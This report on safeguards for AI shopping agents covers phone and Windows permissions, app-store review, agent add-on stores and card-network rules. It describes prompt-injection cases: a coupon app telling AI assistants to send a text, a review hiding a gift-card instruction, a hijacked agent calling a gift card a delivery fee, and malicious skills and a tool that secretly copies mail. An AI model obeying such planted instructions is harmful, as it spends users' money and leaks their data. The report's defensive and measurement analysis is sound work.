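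The common owner also weakens the comparison with certificates. When Google stopped trusting Entrust, it publicly judged another company on evidence that other browser makers could examine. Nobody outside Google can see how often the critic approves an action it should have vetoed. Finding fault with its own agent would also hurt Google in a way that finding fault with Entrust did not.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

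The best evidence would come from outside researchers who attacked the complete system and adapted their attacks to its defences. They would need to repeat the tests with each control switched off in turn. If the results barely changed without the critic, for example, the critic would be adding little. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries, but these reports identify individual flaws and don't show how often attacks work. Researchers could also replace the critic with another company's model to see whether Gemini misses errors that the other model catches.

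The tests would have to include legitimate purchases, because a critic that vetoed everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Useful measures include how many ordinary orders the agent completes within the user's limit, how often it interrupts the user, and how many bad purchases users approve when it asks them to confirm. Google and the banks could also compare the rates at which users dispute agents' purchases and their own.

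Google published figures on encrypted traffic as it extended the "not secure" label, so outsiders could follow what happened after each step. It could likewise turn on the read-only set for a random half of auto browse users first and publish how many tasks failed in each group. Running the same test attacks against both versions would show how much protection the set adds.

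## Operating systems and permissions

Chrome's controls cover only what happens inside Chrome. An agent on a phone might read a login code in the messages app, type it into the shop's app and approve the charge in the bank's app without opening a browser. The operating system runs all three apps, so it could limit the agent in each of them. But phone security works by keeping apps apart, and an agent like this is useful because it can use them together.

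### How a phone keeps apps apart

Suppose a user installs a coupon app on an Android phone. Android runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with files and memory that other apps can't open. To use anything outside its sandbox, the app has to go through the operating system, which checks whether it has the right permission. Without the SEND_SMS permission, the coupon app can't send a text message, no matter how its code is written. This limit is useful because criminals have made money from apps that secretly text premium-rate numbers.

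Suppose the phone also has an agent that reads the screen and taps for the user. The user asks it to find a coupon for ink, and the coupon app displays an instruction for AI assistants to text a certain number to unlock the discount. The agent opens the phone's messaging app, types the text and taps "send". Android allows this because the messaging app holds SEND_SMS. Each app has stayed within its own permissions, but the coupon app has still got its text sent. The agent is again a confused deputy, this time between apps instead of web pages.

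Android's SEND_SMS permission controls whether an app can send texts, whatever their purpose. Android could bar an AI agent from the messaging app, but then the agent couldn't tell the user's family that dinner will be late.

An Android agent can get this kind of access through the accessibility services that screen readers use, but the user has to turn them on. The phone's manufacturer can also give it system privileges that ordinary apps can't get. Laptops are usually more permissive, because a Windows program normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it and can open most of that person's files.

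### What people do when asked for approval

Operating systems often leave doubtful cases to the user. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested how well this worked on Android, which then listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and made users accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones. The second group learned only at the end that the researchers worked on security.

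About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Another 42% of the observed group didn't know the permissions list existed. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money"; 35% knew it let an app make calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. When asked whether an app on their own phone could send texts without their knowledge, nine of the 25 people in the observed group answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

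Five of the 25 participants could describe an app they had refused because of its permissions, although two of the five understood permissions very poorly. Felt and colleagues suggested that careful users could protect the rest by writing reviews. Reviews work for an app because everyone installs the same one, but a reviewer can't warn someone about a purchase an agent is about to make only for them.

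These results are old, and since 2015 Android has asked for sensitive permissions while people are using an app. An agent's request such as "Buy a $200 gift card?" is also much easier to understand than "Read phone state and identity". Comprehension may be less of a problem with agents, but attention could be a bigger one, because an agent may ask several times during one task. Three of Felt and colleagues' participants said, without being asked, that they used to read permissions and had stopped.

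Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Another Anthropic analysis found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

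Feng and colleagues, who analysed the interfaces of 22 agents, warn that a user who has to supervise an agent on a banking site may become complacent, like a driver whose car steers itself, and that the agent might nudge the user towards approval. They didn't test either effect on users. A good experiment would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users rejected.

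A safeguard that relies on confirmation can fail because the agent doesn't ask or because the user doesn't notice the mistake. If an agent asked before 90% of its harmful mistakes and users caught half of those, confirmation would prevent 45% of all harmful mistakes. Asking more often would cover more of the mistakes, but users might catch a smaller share of those they were asked about.

A better design would ask users for permission rarely and let fixed limits handle routine actions. Anthropic found that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The operating system or the shop's checkout should supply the wording of the remaining prompts, because a hijacked agent could describe a gift card as a delivery fee. If the law let a company meet its duty just by showing a prompt, a user who may not have read it would bear the loss.

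### Separate accounts and containers on Windows

Microsoft has started to treat an agent more like a second person using the computer. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview, off by default, in which each agent gets its own account and a separate "workspace" with its own desktop. The agent can click and type there while the user does something else, and it can ask for access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. The user can set Windows to allow this access always, never, or only after asking each time. The agent can also open any app installed for all users of the computer, unless somebody restricts that app.

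An agent runs under its own account, which, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), distinguishes its actions from the user's. An investigator could then tell which of them deleted a file. Microsoft's principles also call for logs that reveal tampering. But folder permissions are coarse, so an agent that needs one printer manual from Documents can get the tax returns there too.

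Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a more flexible system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or an employer lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks the rest. One option isolates a single process, such as code the agent has just written. Another gives the agent its own identity and a session separate from the user's screen and clipboard. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft sets up Windows as an OS* (2026) reported that when the preview came out in June, Microsoft warned in the project's notes against treating any of its settings as a security boundary. Microsoft made MXC generally available in October.

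Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but it may not change those settings, even if it decides that would be the quickest way to finish. Microsoft argues that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." This restriction is a good safeguard if a model's training fails, because the agent can't give itself more access.

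MXC would do less for the ink buyer. It could stop the agent from sending a gift-card code to an outsider's website by restricting the agent to the shop's address. But the shop sells both the gift card and the $60 cartridge at that address, and MXC's list of files and addresses doesn't include prices.

Microsoft has opened MXC to other developers' agents. OpenClaw, an independent agent, already runs on it, and Microsoft names OpenAI and Manus among its partners. Employers can also use Microsoft's tools to decide which agents their staff may run. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview in which a work computer with an unapproved agent loses access to company data. This gives employers a lot of control, but it doesn't help someone who uses an agent to shop at home.

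### Set actions on Android and iPhones

Phone makers are also trying to reduce the need for an agent to tap through other apps. With Android's AppFunctions, an app offers a list of actions, such as "create a note", and an agent calls one directly. A shop's app could offer an action for buying ink that accepts a maximum price. The user's $40 limit would then reach the shop's software, which could reject a $60 order. The shop could also leave gift card purchases off its list of actions.

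However, the app's maker decides what goes on that list. A shop might let agents place orders but not cancel subscriptions, so the user would have to cancel them by hand.

Agents' access is also narrow. Google's developer reference *android.app.appfunctions* says only "trusted, system-privileged applications" can use other apps' functions, so an ordinary agent from an app store can't use them just because the user wants it to. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, an approved agent gets "always allow" access by default to apps that haven't adopted newer user controls, though the user can restrict this in the phone's settings.

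From Android 17, the system also hides the calling agent's identity from an app. This prevents a shop from favouring one agent, but the shop also can't record which agent placed an order or block only the one that keeps making mistakes. Android would have to do both.

For apps that offer no such actions, Google is developing a system in which the agent operates the app's screen. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes an early version for Gemini on a few Samsung and Pixel phones, limited to selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps. The user can watch the agent work, take over at any point and get an alert before a purchase. As with auto browse in Chrome, the last safeguard depends on the user paying attention.

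Apple's App Intents work much like AppFunctions. An app's developer defines actions that Siri, Shortcuts and Spotlight can run, and can require the user to unlock the phone or confirm first. An ordinary iPhone app can't tap inside another app. This blocks the text-message attack, but it also stops a rival assistant from doing what the Android agent did.

| Design | Agents it serves | What it limits | What it records or shows |
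|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | Copilot and other agents that use the workspace | Folders, apps and the view of the user's desktop | Actions under the agent's own account |
| MXC | Any agent whose developer adopts it | Files and network addresses | In a separate session, activity under the agent's own identity |
| Android AppFunctions | Agents with system privileges | Actions the app hasn't offered | No caller's name for the app, from Android 17 |
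| Android screen automation, early version | Gemini | Apps outside a selected list | Notifications and a live view |
| Apple App Intents | Siri, Shortcuts and Spotlight | Actions the app hasn't offered | Whatever the app itself records |

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant based on its Doubao chatbot. It came on a 3,499-yuan (about $500) Nubia phone made by ZTE. A user could ask for the cheapest ink, and the assistant would open several shopping apps in turn, read their screens and tap through to the best offer.

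ByteDance's assistant on the ZTE phone used INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that lets software simulate touches in any app. Ordinary apps can't get this permission, but ZTE could grant it as the phone's maker. ByteDance said that users had to authorise the assistant first, and that it handed payments and identity checks back to them.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out or warned of an abnormal login. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Users also had trouble with Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its payment app Alipay, and several banking apps. On 5 December, ByteDance announced that it would restrict the assistant in financial apps, in apps that pay users rewards for activity, and in some competitive games.

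There were real security reasons for these restrictions. A bank that receives simulated touches can't easily tell an assistant from a thief who has taken control of the phone. An assistant that reads WeChat also reads messages from people who never agreed to it. ByteDance said it didn't store screen contents on its servers, but WeChat had no way to check. Automated play can cheat other players or a rewards scheme. A Tencent representative told Chinese media that WeChat had done nothing special and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls.

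The commercial reasons are an inference from how these companies make money. Taobao sells ads to merchants, and an assistant that goes straight to the lowest price makes those ads less valuable. Tencent and Alibaba also have their own assistants. In January 2026, Alibaba let its Qwen assistant order from Taobao and pay through Alipay, so it didn't object to agents that shop. Qwen uses Alibaba's own connections instead of simulated touches, which does make a difference to security. But if Alibaba refused to offer ByteDance the same connections on the same terms, security would be a much weaker justification.

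It also matters which action an app blocks. Stopping an unknown program at the payment screen protects the user's money, while stopping it from comparing ink prices mostly protects the shop, unless the traffic is very heavy. The first restriction would be much easier to defend under the proportionality test that Pattison and colleagues propose.

ByteDance had its own commercial interest, since people who shop through its assistant depend less on other companies' apps. Its partner ZTE, which made the phone, had already let the assistant cross the boundaries between apps, so those companies had to protect their apps themselves. A legal duty on operating systems would have to cover both Google and phone makers that modify Android.

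### Testing the limits on rival agents

Microsoft's June description of MXC gives no figures on how often attacks succeed against agents running inside it. Outside researchers could measure this by running Microsoft's agent and several rivals on the same device, with the same ordinary tasks and planted attacks, first without MXC's limits and then with them.

Suppose attackers hijacked Gemini in 4 of every 100 attempts without the limits and 1 with them, and hijacked a rival agent in 12 without them and 3 with them. The limits would have stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks in both cases, so they would work for an agent that Google didn't make. Google might still object that 3 in 100 is too many. It could then publish the maximum hijacking rate it allows for any agent with system privileges, including Gemini.

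The researchers would also need to count how many ordinary tasks each agent completed. If Gemini could order ink but a rival with the same safety record couldn't because it lacked a permission, the limit would protect Google's position more than the user. Windows is the easier place to start because other companies' agents already run in MXC. On Android, a rival would first need Gemini's privileges, which EU rules on access to phone features might help it get.

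Researchers should test the logs separately. They could have one of several agents send an unwanted text, then give an outside investigator only the phone's records. The investigator should be able to work out which agent sent the text, which app the instruction came from and whether the user approved.

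## App-store review as a safety check

An app store can refuse an agent before anyone installs it. Apple and Google have reviewed apps this way for years, and both publish large figures for what they stop. Those figures mostly count the bad apps that reviewers caught, so they are a poor measure of the harm to users, which comes from the apps reviewers missed.

### From submission to removal

A company that wants to offer a shopping agent on the iPhone uploads a finished version of its app, with a description and notes for the reviewer. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a demo account or demo mode if the app has a login, and tell developers to turn on any servers the app relies on so that the reviewer can try the app. Apple scans the app for malware, and a reviewer checks it against the guidelines. If the reviewer rejects it, the company can change it and resubmit it, or appeal. Updates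 go through review too. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within a day.

Google Play relies more on automated checks, though people also review some apps. Developers with new personal accounts must test an app with at least 12 people for 14 days before publishing it. After release, the Play Protect scanner looks for harmful apps on Android phones, including apps from outside Google's store, and can disable them.

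Both companies can later remove an app or close its developer's account. But removing an app from a store doesn't by itself delete it from phones that already have it, so an agent provider could still serve its existing users.

### What the official figures count

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. Google says it kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules off Google Play in the same year, down from 2.36 million in 2024. Google argues that its defences now deter bad developers, but the number would also fall if its review process had become worse at spotting bad apps.

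The number of harmful apps that stores reject can't show which store is safer unless we also know how many each one missed. Suppose one store receives 2,100 harmful apps and another receives 10,000, and each rejects 2,000. Both would report the same number of rejections, though the first let 100 harmful apps through and the second let through 8,000.

| Figure for 2025 | What it shows | What it leaves open |
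|---|---|---|
| Apple rejected over 2 million submissions | Review often stops or delays an app | How many were dangerous, and how many passed after a small correction |
| Apple rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations | Reviewers look at how apps handle data | How many apps were spying and how many had only left out a disclosure |
| Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions with hidden or undocumented features | Review finds some concealed functions | How many it didn't find |
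| Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for changing after approval to commit fraud | Many apps that passed review later turned bad | How long they were available and how much users lost |
| Apple stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions | Its payment checks block a lot of suspected fraud | How well reviewers judge apps |

The 59,000 removals in 2025 are the most relevant to agents. They were for what Apple calls bait-and-switch, such as a developer altering a calculator or puzzle app after review. Apple made just over 17,000 such removals in 2024. The totals don't show whether far more developers tried this in 2025 or Apple got better at catching them.

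Rejection counts also don't show how often Apple wrongly penalizes legitimate developers. The OECD's AI-generated summary *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud* (2026) reports that Apple's screening wrongly flagged some of them. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the company behind an AI photo editor describes a notice accusing it of repeatedly breaking the rules to evade review. The post alone doesn't show whether Apple was right. If Apple closed an honest agent provider's account by mistake, its count of terminated developers would still include that provider.

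### Evidence from a trial and from researchers

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its control of iPhone apps, and the court examined app review closely in its 2021 judgment. About 500 people were reviewing about 100,000 submissions a week, which is 40 per reviewer per working day, or about 12 minutes each. By 2025 the volume had grown to about 175,000 a week, though Apple also uses more automation now.

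Epic's expert argued that the iPhone's operating system provides most of the phone's security and that app review adds little. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that human reviewers do add some protection against apps that trick people, such as a fake banking app that asks for a password. A sandbox can't stop a user from typing a password into the wrong app. She accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's restrictions, but found that Apple could review apps without being their only distributor.

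The trial also showed how little Apple could measure. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that Macs, which can run software from outside Apple's store, had an unacceptable amount of malware. The judge doubted the comparison with iPhones because Apple collected malware data from Macs but not from iPhones. Epic also produced messages in which the head of an Apple anti-fraud team compared app review to bringing "a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". That criticism is more telling from an Apple employee than it would have been from Epic, but it isn't a measurement either.

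The evidence about Google Play is better. Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge studied 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019, using data from security software on the devices. Google Play supplied 87% of all app installations and 67% of installations of unwanted apps, which include malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising. About 0.6% of the apps from Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% of those from other Android stores.

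Google Play was therefore the safer place to get an app, but most bad apps still came from it because so many people used it. Review probably explains part of the difference between stores, but dishonest developers may also prefer stores that check less. The study also counted only bad apps that security companies had learned to recognise, so it would have missed a new kind of harm.

In 2013, Tielei Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested Apple's review by submitting an iPhone app with deliberate flaws in its code. Apple approved it. The researchers then used the flaws to rearrange the app's code remotely, so that it could send messages and take photographs without the user's knowledge. They installed the app on their own test devices and removed it from the store within minutes, and nobody else downloaded it. The app passed review because the harmful sequence of steps did not exist when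 Apple examined the code.

### Nudify apps and the October 2026 rules

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. They are the closest test so far of how app stores would handle agents, because the harmful model can run on a remote server, and a tool that changes someone's outfit in a photo can often remove it too.

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 of these apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. They had 705 million downloads and an estimated $117 million in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Apple, Google Under Fire for Hosting AI Apps*. Downloads indicate the apps' reach, but many people may have used them only for harmless edits.

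Apple's and Google's app stores already banned nudify apps. In April, the Tech Transparency Project opened new accounts and tried seven search terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. About 40% of the top results in each store could undress women in photos, according to eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads*. The group's own report, *Dangerous by Design*, adds that both stores ran advertisements for nudify apps in some results and that their search boxes suggested further terms. After Bloomberg and the group contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 of the apps and Google removed seven.

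The watchdog found the apps by typing obvious words into the stores' search boxes, so the difficulty of detection probably doesn't explain these failures. The stores also had a reason to look less hard, because they earn money from advertisements and in-app purchases.

San Francisco officials demanded that Apple remove eight apps. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple took down several in July after legal action. *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a more encouraging case, in which users complained that people were making sexualised fakes with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Apple warned xAI that it would remove the Grok app, and approved an update after xAI added safeguards. Apple could not inspect or retrain Grok's model itself, but xAI could, and the threat of removal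 led xAI to act.

Apple revised its App Store guidelines on 16 October 2026. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) relates the change to the January and April investigations. Rule 1.2, on user-generated content, now mentions nonconsensual intimate imagery and covers AI content-creation apps. A new rule, 2.5.19, forbids developers from misrepresenting an app's purpose during review and then revealing harmful functions after approval. If they break it, Apple can remove the app and expel them from its developer program, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

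Apple's guidelines changed less than its announcement might suggest. The April version already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and required developers to describe every change in functionality to the reviewer. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) found that the announcement and the rules differ in wording. According to the announcement, apps must "proactively prevent and remove" AI intimate imagery, but Rule 1.2 requires much the same as before: a filter, a way to report content, a way to block abusive users, and contact details. It makes developers responsible for removing what gets through.

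Clearer penalties may deter some developers, but they don't make a hidden function easier to find. 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that the research group AI Forensics traced a network of 444 related apps. One app on Google Play offered new hairstyles and outfits to anyone who installed it directly from the store. People who arrived through certain ads on Meta's services could see a different interface, loaded from the web, that made sexual images. A reviewer who installed the app directly from the store would not have seen that interface.

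On 11 September, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. That was before Apple's new rule, so the count doesn't show whether the rule works. Repeating the study in 2027 could, especially if the researchers again reached the apps through advertisements, as customers did.

### Why an agent is harder to review

Suppose a reviewer tests a shopping agent and it buys ink for under $40 without trouble. Over the next three days, the provider switches to a cheaper model that is easier to hijack, then changes the agent's standing instructions so that it searches one stationery chain first in return for a commission, and another company alters a price-comparison tool that the agent uses. None of these changes alters the app file that the reviewer approved, so none has to go through review as an update.

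Apple's guidelines deal with parts of this. They restrict apps from downloading code that changes what the apps do, but a new model on the provider's server isn't code that the phone downloads. They also allow apps to offer chatbots and plug-ins that aren't part of the app's own file, and hold the developer responsible for them. 9to5Mac reported that an earlier round of changes required apps to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. These rules set out an honest provider's duties, but they don't give Apple a way to detect when an agent starts behaving differently.

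An agent may also behave differently from one run to the next. If it buys the wrong item once in every 200 purchases, a reviewer who tries five purchases has a 97.5% chance of seeing no mistake. The reviewer would learn much more from a short test of a calculator, because a calculator that adds two numbers correctly once will do so again.

App-store review also has limited reach. In the EU and Japan, developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces after a narrower check that Apple calls notarization. Under the April guidelines, the ban on hidden features applied to those apps, but the rule on user-generated content did not. Apple also says that in one month it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from unapproved sources. Agents that people use through a website don't need an app store.

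### Stores for agents and their add-ons

Some agents now have stores where users find add-ons that give the agent new abilities. OpenClaw's store, ClawHub, offers "skills", which are written instructions that may come with code. Early in 2026, anyone could publish a skill if they had a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then in the store and found that 341 were malicious. All but six seemed to belong to one campaign, which tricked users into installing a password-stealing program by presenting it as necessary.

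That is about 12% of the listings, although the figure doesn't measure how often people installed them. OpenClaw then began scanning skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, and repeating the scans daily. OpenClaw warned that the scans would not catch everything. A scanner can detect a known password-stealing program but may miss an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, because the instruction may contain no suspicious code.

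Updates can also make a safe add-on malicious. In 2025, Koi Security found that a tool for sending email through an agent had gone through 15 clean versions before the sixteenth began secretly copying every message to an outside address. The developer had published it on npm, a public code library that doesn't review packages as an app store does, but even a review would have missed the change if it had covered only the first version.

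When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps in December 2025, it tried to limit such changes. Its submission rules lock the names and descriptions of an app's tools once the app is published, and developers must submit any changes for another review. This prevents a developer from adding new instructions to a tool's description without review. But the tool still runs on the developer's server, so the developer can change the results it returns without changing its description.

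Apple may face this problem on a larger scale. On 6 December 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple had internally discussed a store for AI agents. *Apple Considers Dedicated App Store for Agentic AI* (Cross, 2026) describes one idea, in which an iPhone app would install its developer's own agent, which Siri could then use. The agent might be installed automatically with the app, according to *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents* (Levytam, 2026). Apple has announced nothing, and these plans may never become a product.

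Under such a design, someone who downloaded a shop's app to track a parcel could also get the shop's agent, so reviewers would have to judge two products at once. But because Siri would pass requests to the agent, Apple might be able to record which agents failed or drew complaints after approval. Apple has much less chance to do that when an agent works entirely inside its own app.

### Age checks at the app store

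Some American states have already tried moving the duty to check users' ages from app makers to app stores. A law Utah passed in March 2025 requires stores to verify users' ages, link children's accounts to a parent's, get the parent's consent to downloads and purchases, and tell app makers the user's age group. Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws that year. Under California's lighter approach, due to start in January 2027, the person setting up a device enters the user's age without having to prove it, and the system passes an age range to apps that request it.

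Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supports making app stores responsible for checking ages. It argues that parents should be able to approve apps in one place instead of proving a child's age to dozens of companies. Apple objects that the Utah and Texas approach makes everyone hand over sensitive information, even to download a weather app. Google says Meta is trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others, and that the laws would reveal to millions of developers which users are children, whether or not the developers need to know. Google supported California's version. Each company favours rules that give more of the work to others, but Apple and Google's privacy objection is valid regardless of their interests.

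The first court to rule on one of these laws blocked it. On 23 December 2025, nine days before the Texas law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman issued a preliminary injunction on free-speech grounds. He compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check the age of every customer at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could buy a book. Texas appealed. A duty to test shopping agents for fraud would raise different legal questions, because it wouldn't restrict what people can read. But the ruling suggests that a duty covering every app will be harder to defend than one aimed at the apps that cause the harm.

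California's law divides the work according to what each company knows. The app store or operating system provider knows roughly how old the user is, and the app maker knows which parts of its service are unsuitable for children. A model developer could also learn from an age range that a 12-year-old user is a child, but it would still have to make the model respond suitably.

### What review would have to measure

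A store would need to measure how often an agent fails, both before and after approving it. If an agent makes a mistake in one of every 200 purchases on average, a tester needs to run about 600 purchases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A person could not do that in 12 minutes, but software could do it in a mock shop, with product reviews written to mislead the agent on some of the pages. The provider could run most of the tests and submit the results, and the store could repeat a random sample. Apple's *App Review* page already asks for outside documents in special cases, such as proof of regulatory clearance for an app that works with medical hardware.

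Providers would also have to tell the store when they changed the model, the standing instructions or the tools, and run the tests again. An agent that changed every week would need about 31,000 test purchases a year. Since a dishonest provider wouldn't report its changes, the store would also need to make unannounced purchases from ordinary-looking accounts on ordinary phones. Some of these purchases should start from the agent's advertisements.

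The store's own reviewers need testing as well. Suppose an independent group submitted 200 agents with hidden faults and 200 sound ones, without telling the reviewers which were which. If the reviewers approved 30 of the faulty agents and rejected 10 of the sound ones, their error rates would be 15% and 5% respectively. No one can calculate either rate from Apple's 2 million rejections. The group could then change the behaviour of some approved agents a month later and record how many days the store took to notice.

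## Card-network rules and purchases by agents

App stores judge agents mostly before people use them, while card networks rely more on monitoring shops after they start taking payments. A network counts fraud cases and complaints against a shop and charges the shop's bank if there are too many. Visa and Mastercard have governed millions of shops this way without owning them. But they built the system for people who decide what to buy when they pay, and an agent may order ink while its user is asleep.

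### How a network governs shops it does not own

The ink shop usually has a contract with its bank, called the acquirer, which collects card payments for it, but not with Visa. The acquirer has a contract with Visa, and so does the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. Electronic Payments International describes Visa's rules as a binding contract between Visa and each member. When a shop breaks a rule, Visa charges the acquirer, which can pass the charge on to the shop or stop serving it.

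Chargebacks let customers start this process. If the ink never arrives and the shop won't refund it, the user complains to the issuer. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer takes it from the shop. The shop can reply with evidence, such as proof of delivery, and if the banks still disagree, the network decides. If the shop has disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers have reason to check new shops before taking them on.

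Card networks also monitor the total number of fraud reports and disputes on a shop's online payments. Since April 2026, an American shop has been over Visa's limit if these reach 1.5% of its payments and number at least 1,500 in a month. Visa then charges the acquirer $8 for each report or dispute. Suppose the ink shop takes 100,000 online Visa payments a month and has 1,400 reports and disputes, which is under the limit. If agents order the wrong cartridges and their users dispute another 200 payments, the total rises to 1,600 and the bill is $12,800. The shop would probably end up paying for the agents' mistakes, while the agent providers would pay nothing.

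An acquirer that drops a shop for serious misconduct must add it to a database that Mastercard runs, where it stays for five years. Other acquirers check the database, so the shop may struggle to accept cards at all.

Contracts don't guarantee good practice, though. The card companies require every business that handles card numbers to follow a security standard, PCI DSS. Verizon's 2020 *Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed had stayed fully compliant in 2019. An agent provider that handles real card numbers has to meet the standard too, which is one reason to use payment tokens instead.

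### The chip liability shift

The card networks' best-known success came from changing who paid for fraud. Before October 2015, the issuing bank usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop. From that month, the networks put the loss on whichever side lacked chip technology, though no law required either side to upgrade. The shop's side paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop still read the magnetic stripe, and the bank paid if the shop had a chip reader but the bank had issued a card without a chip.

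According to Visa, the number of American shop locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in March 2019. Over the same period, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at the shops that had upgraded. That figure excludes shops that hadn't upgraded and the kinds of fraud that chips don't prevent.

The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) gives a less favorable picture of the first year. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but remote card fraud, which includes online fraud, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total increased. Online shopping was growing anyway, so criminals switching from shops to websites explain only part of the rise. But a chip doesn't protect purchases made without a card reader, including those made by agents.

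### Following the money behind spam

Two studies of spam tested whether intervening in payments is a good way to stop wrongdoing online. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They concentrated on spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most of the advertised sites belonged to 45 affiliate programs, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

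The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 were ultimately charged. Of those 56 orders, 49 arrived. A cooperating card issuer told the researchers which bank had collected each payment. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

A spammer can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but a program that loses its bank has to persuade another to take it on, which can take weeks and require a deposit. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that Western issuers refuse certain payments to the few banks involved. They had shown that the programs depended on those banks, but they hadn't yet seen what would happen if the banks withdrew.

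*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) used hundreds of test purchases over about two years to study how complaints to card networks affected illicit online sellers. Owners of software and drug brands made similar purchases to identify the sellers' banks, known as acquirers, and then complained to the card networks. The networks passed the complaints to the acquirers, which could close the sellers' accounts or face penalties. Programs selling counterfeit software suffered most where a brand owner kept complaining, because each replacement account soon drew another complaint. One marketer wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The surviving programs screened customers more strictly to keep out test buyers, which also lost them sales.

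The loss of particular bank accounts after particular complaints is fairly direct evidence that the pressure worked, although this was not a controlled experiment. SpamIt, one of the largest spam programs, had already closed in autumn 2010, and Microsoft helped shut down a huge network of spam-sending computers in March 2011.

The method would work against some harmful uses of agents but not others. The operator of a fake Walmart store needs a bank account to collect agents' payments, so test purchases could expose the bank. A person who hides a gift-card instruction in a review at an honest shop doesn't need an account, because the money goes to the shop and the attacker collects only the gift card's code. Cutting off the shop's bank would punish the wrong business. To stop that purchase, a bank or shop needs to know more about the agent and what its user wanted.

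### Proving which agent has arrived

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy black ink for at most $40 and goes to bed. The shop first has to decide whether the visitor to its website is a legitimate agent, a scraper or a thief's program.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets a program identify itself with a digital signature. The agent provider publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which the agent uses to sign part of each request, including the shop's address and the time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this method. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to check the signature against it. An impostor that copies the agent's name fails this check because it doesn't have the secret key.

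The law firm FBT Gibbons describes three parts to Visa's protocol. The first is a signature showing that the network has approved the agent. The second links the agent to a customer the shop may already know, and the third ties the request to the payment details. With all three, the shop can confirm that an approved agent sent the order for a particular customer and that nobody altered the signed data on the way.

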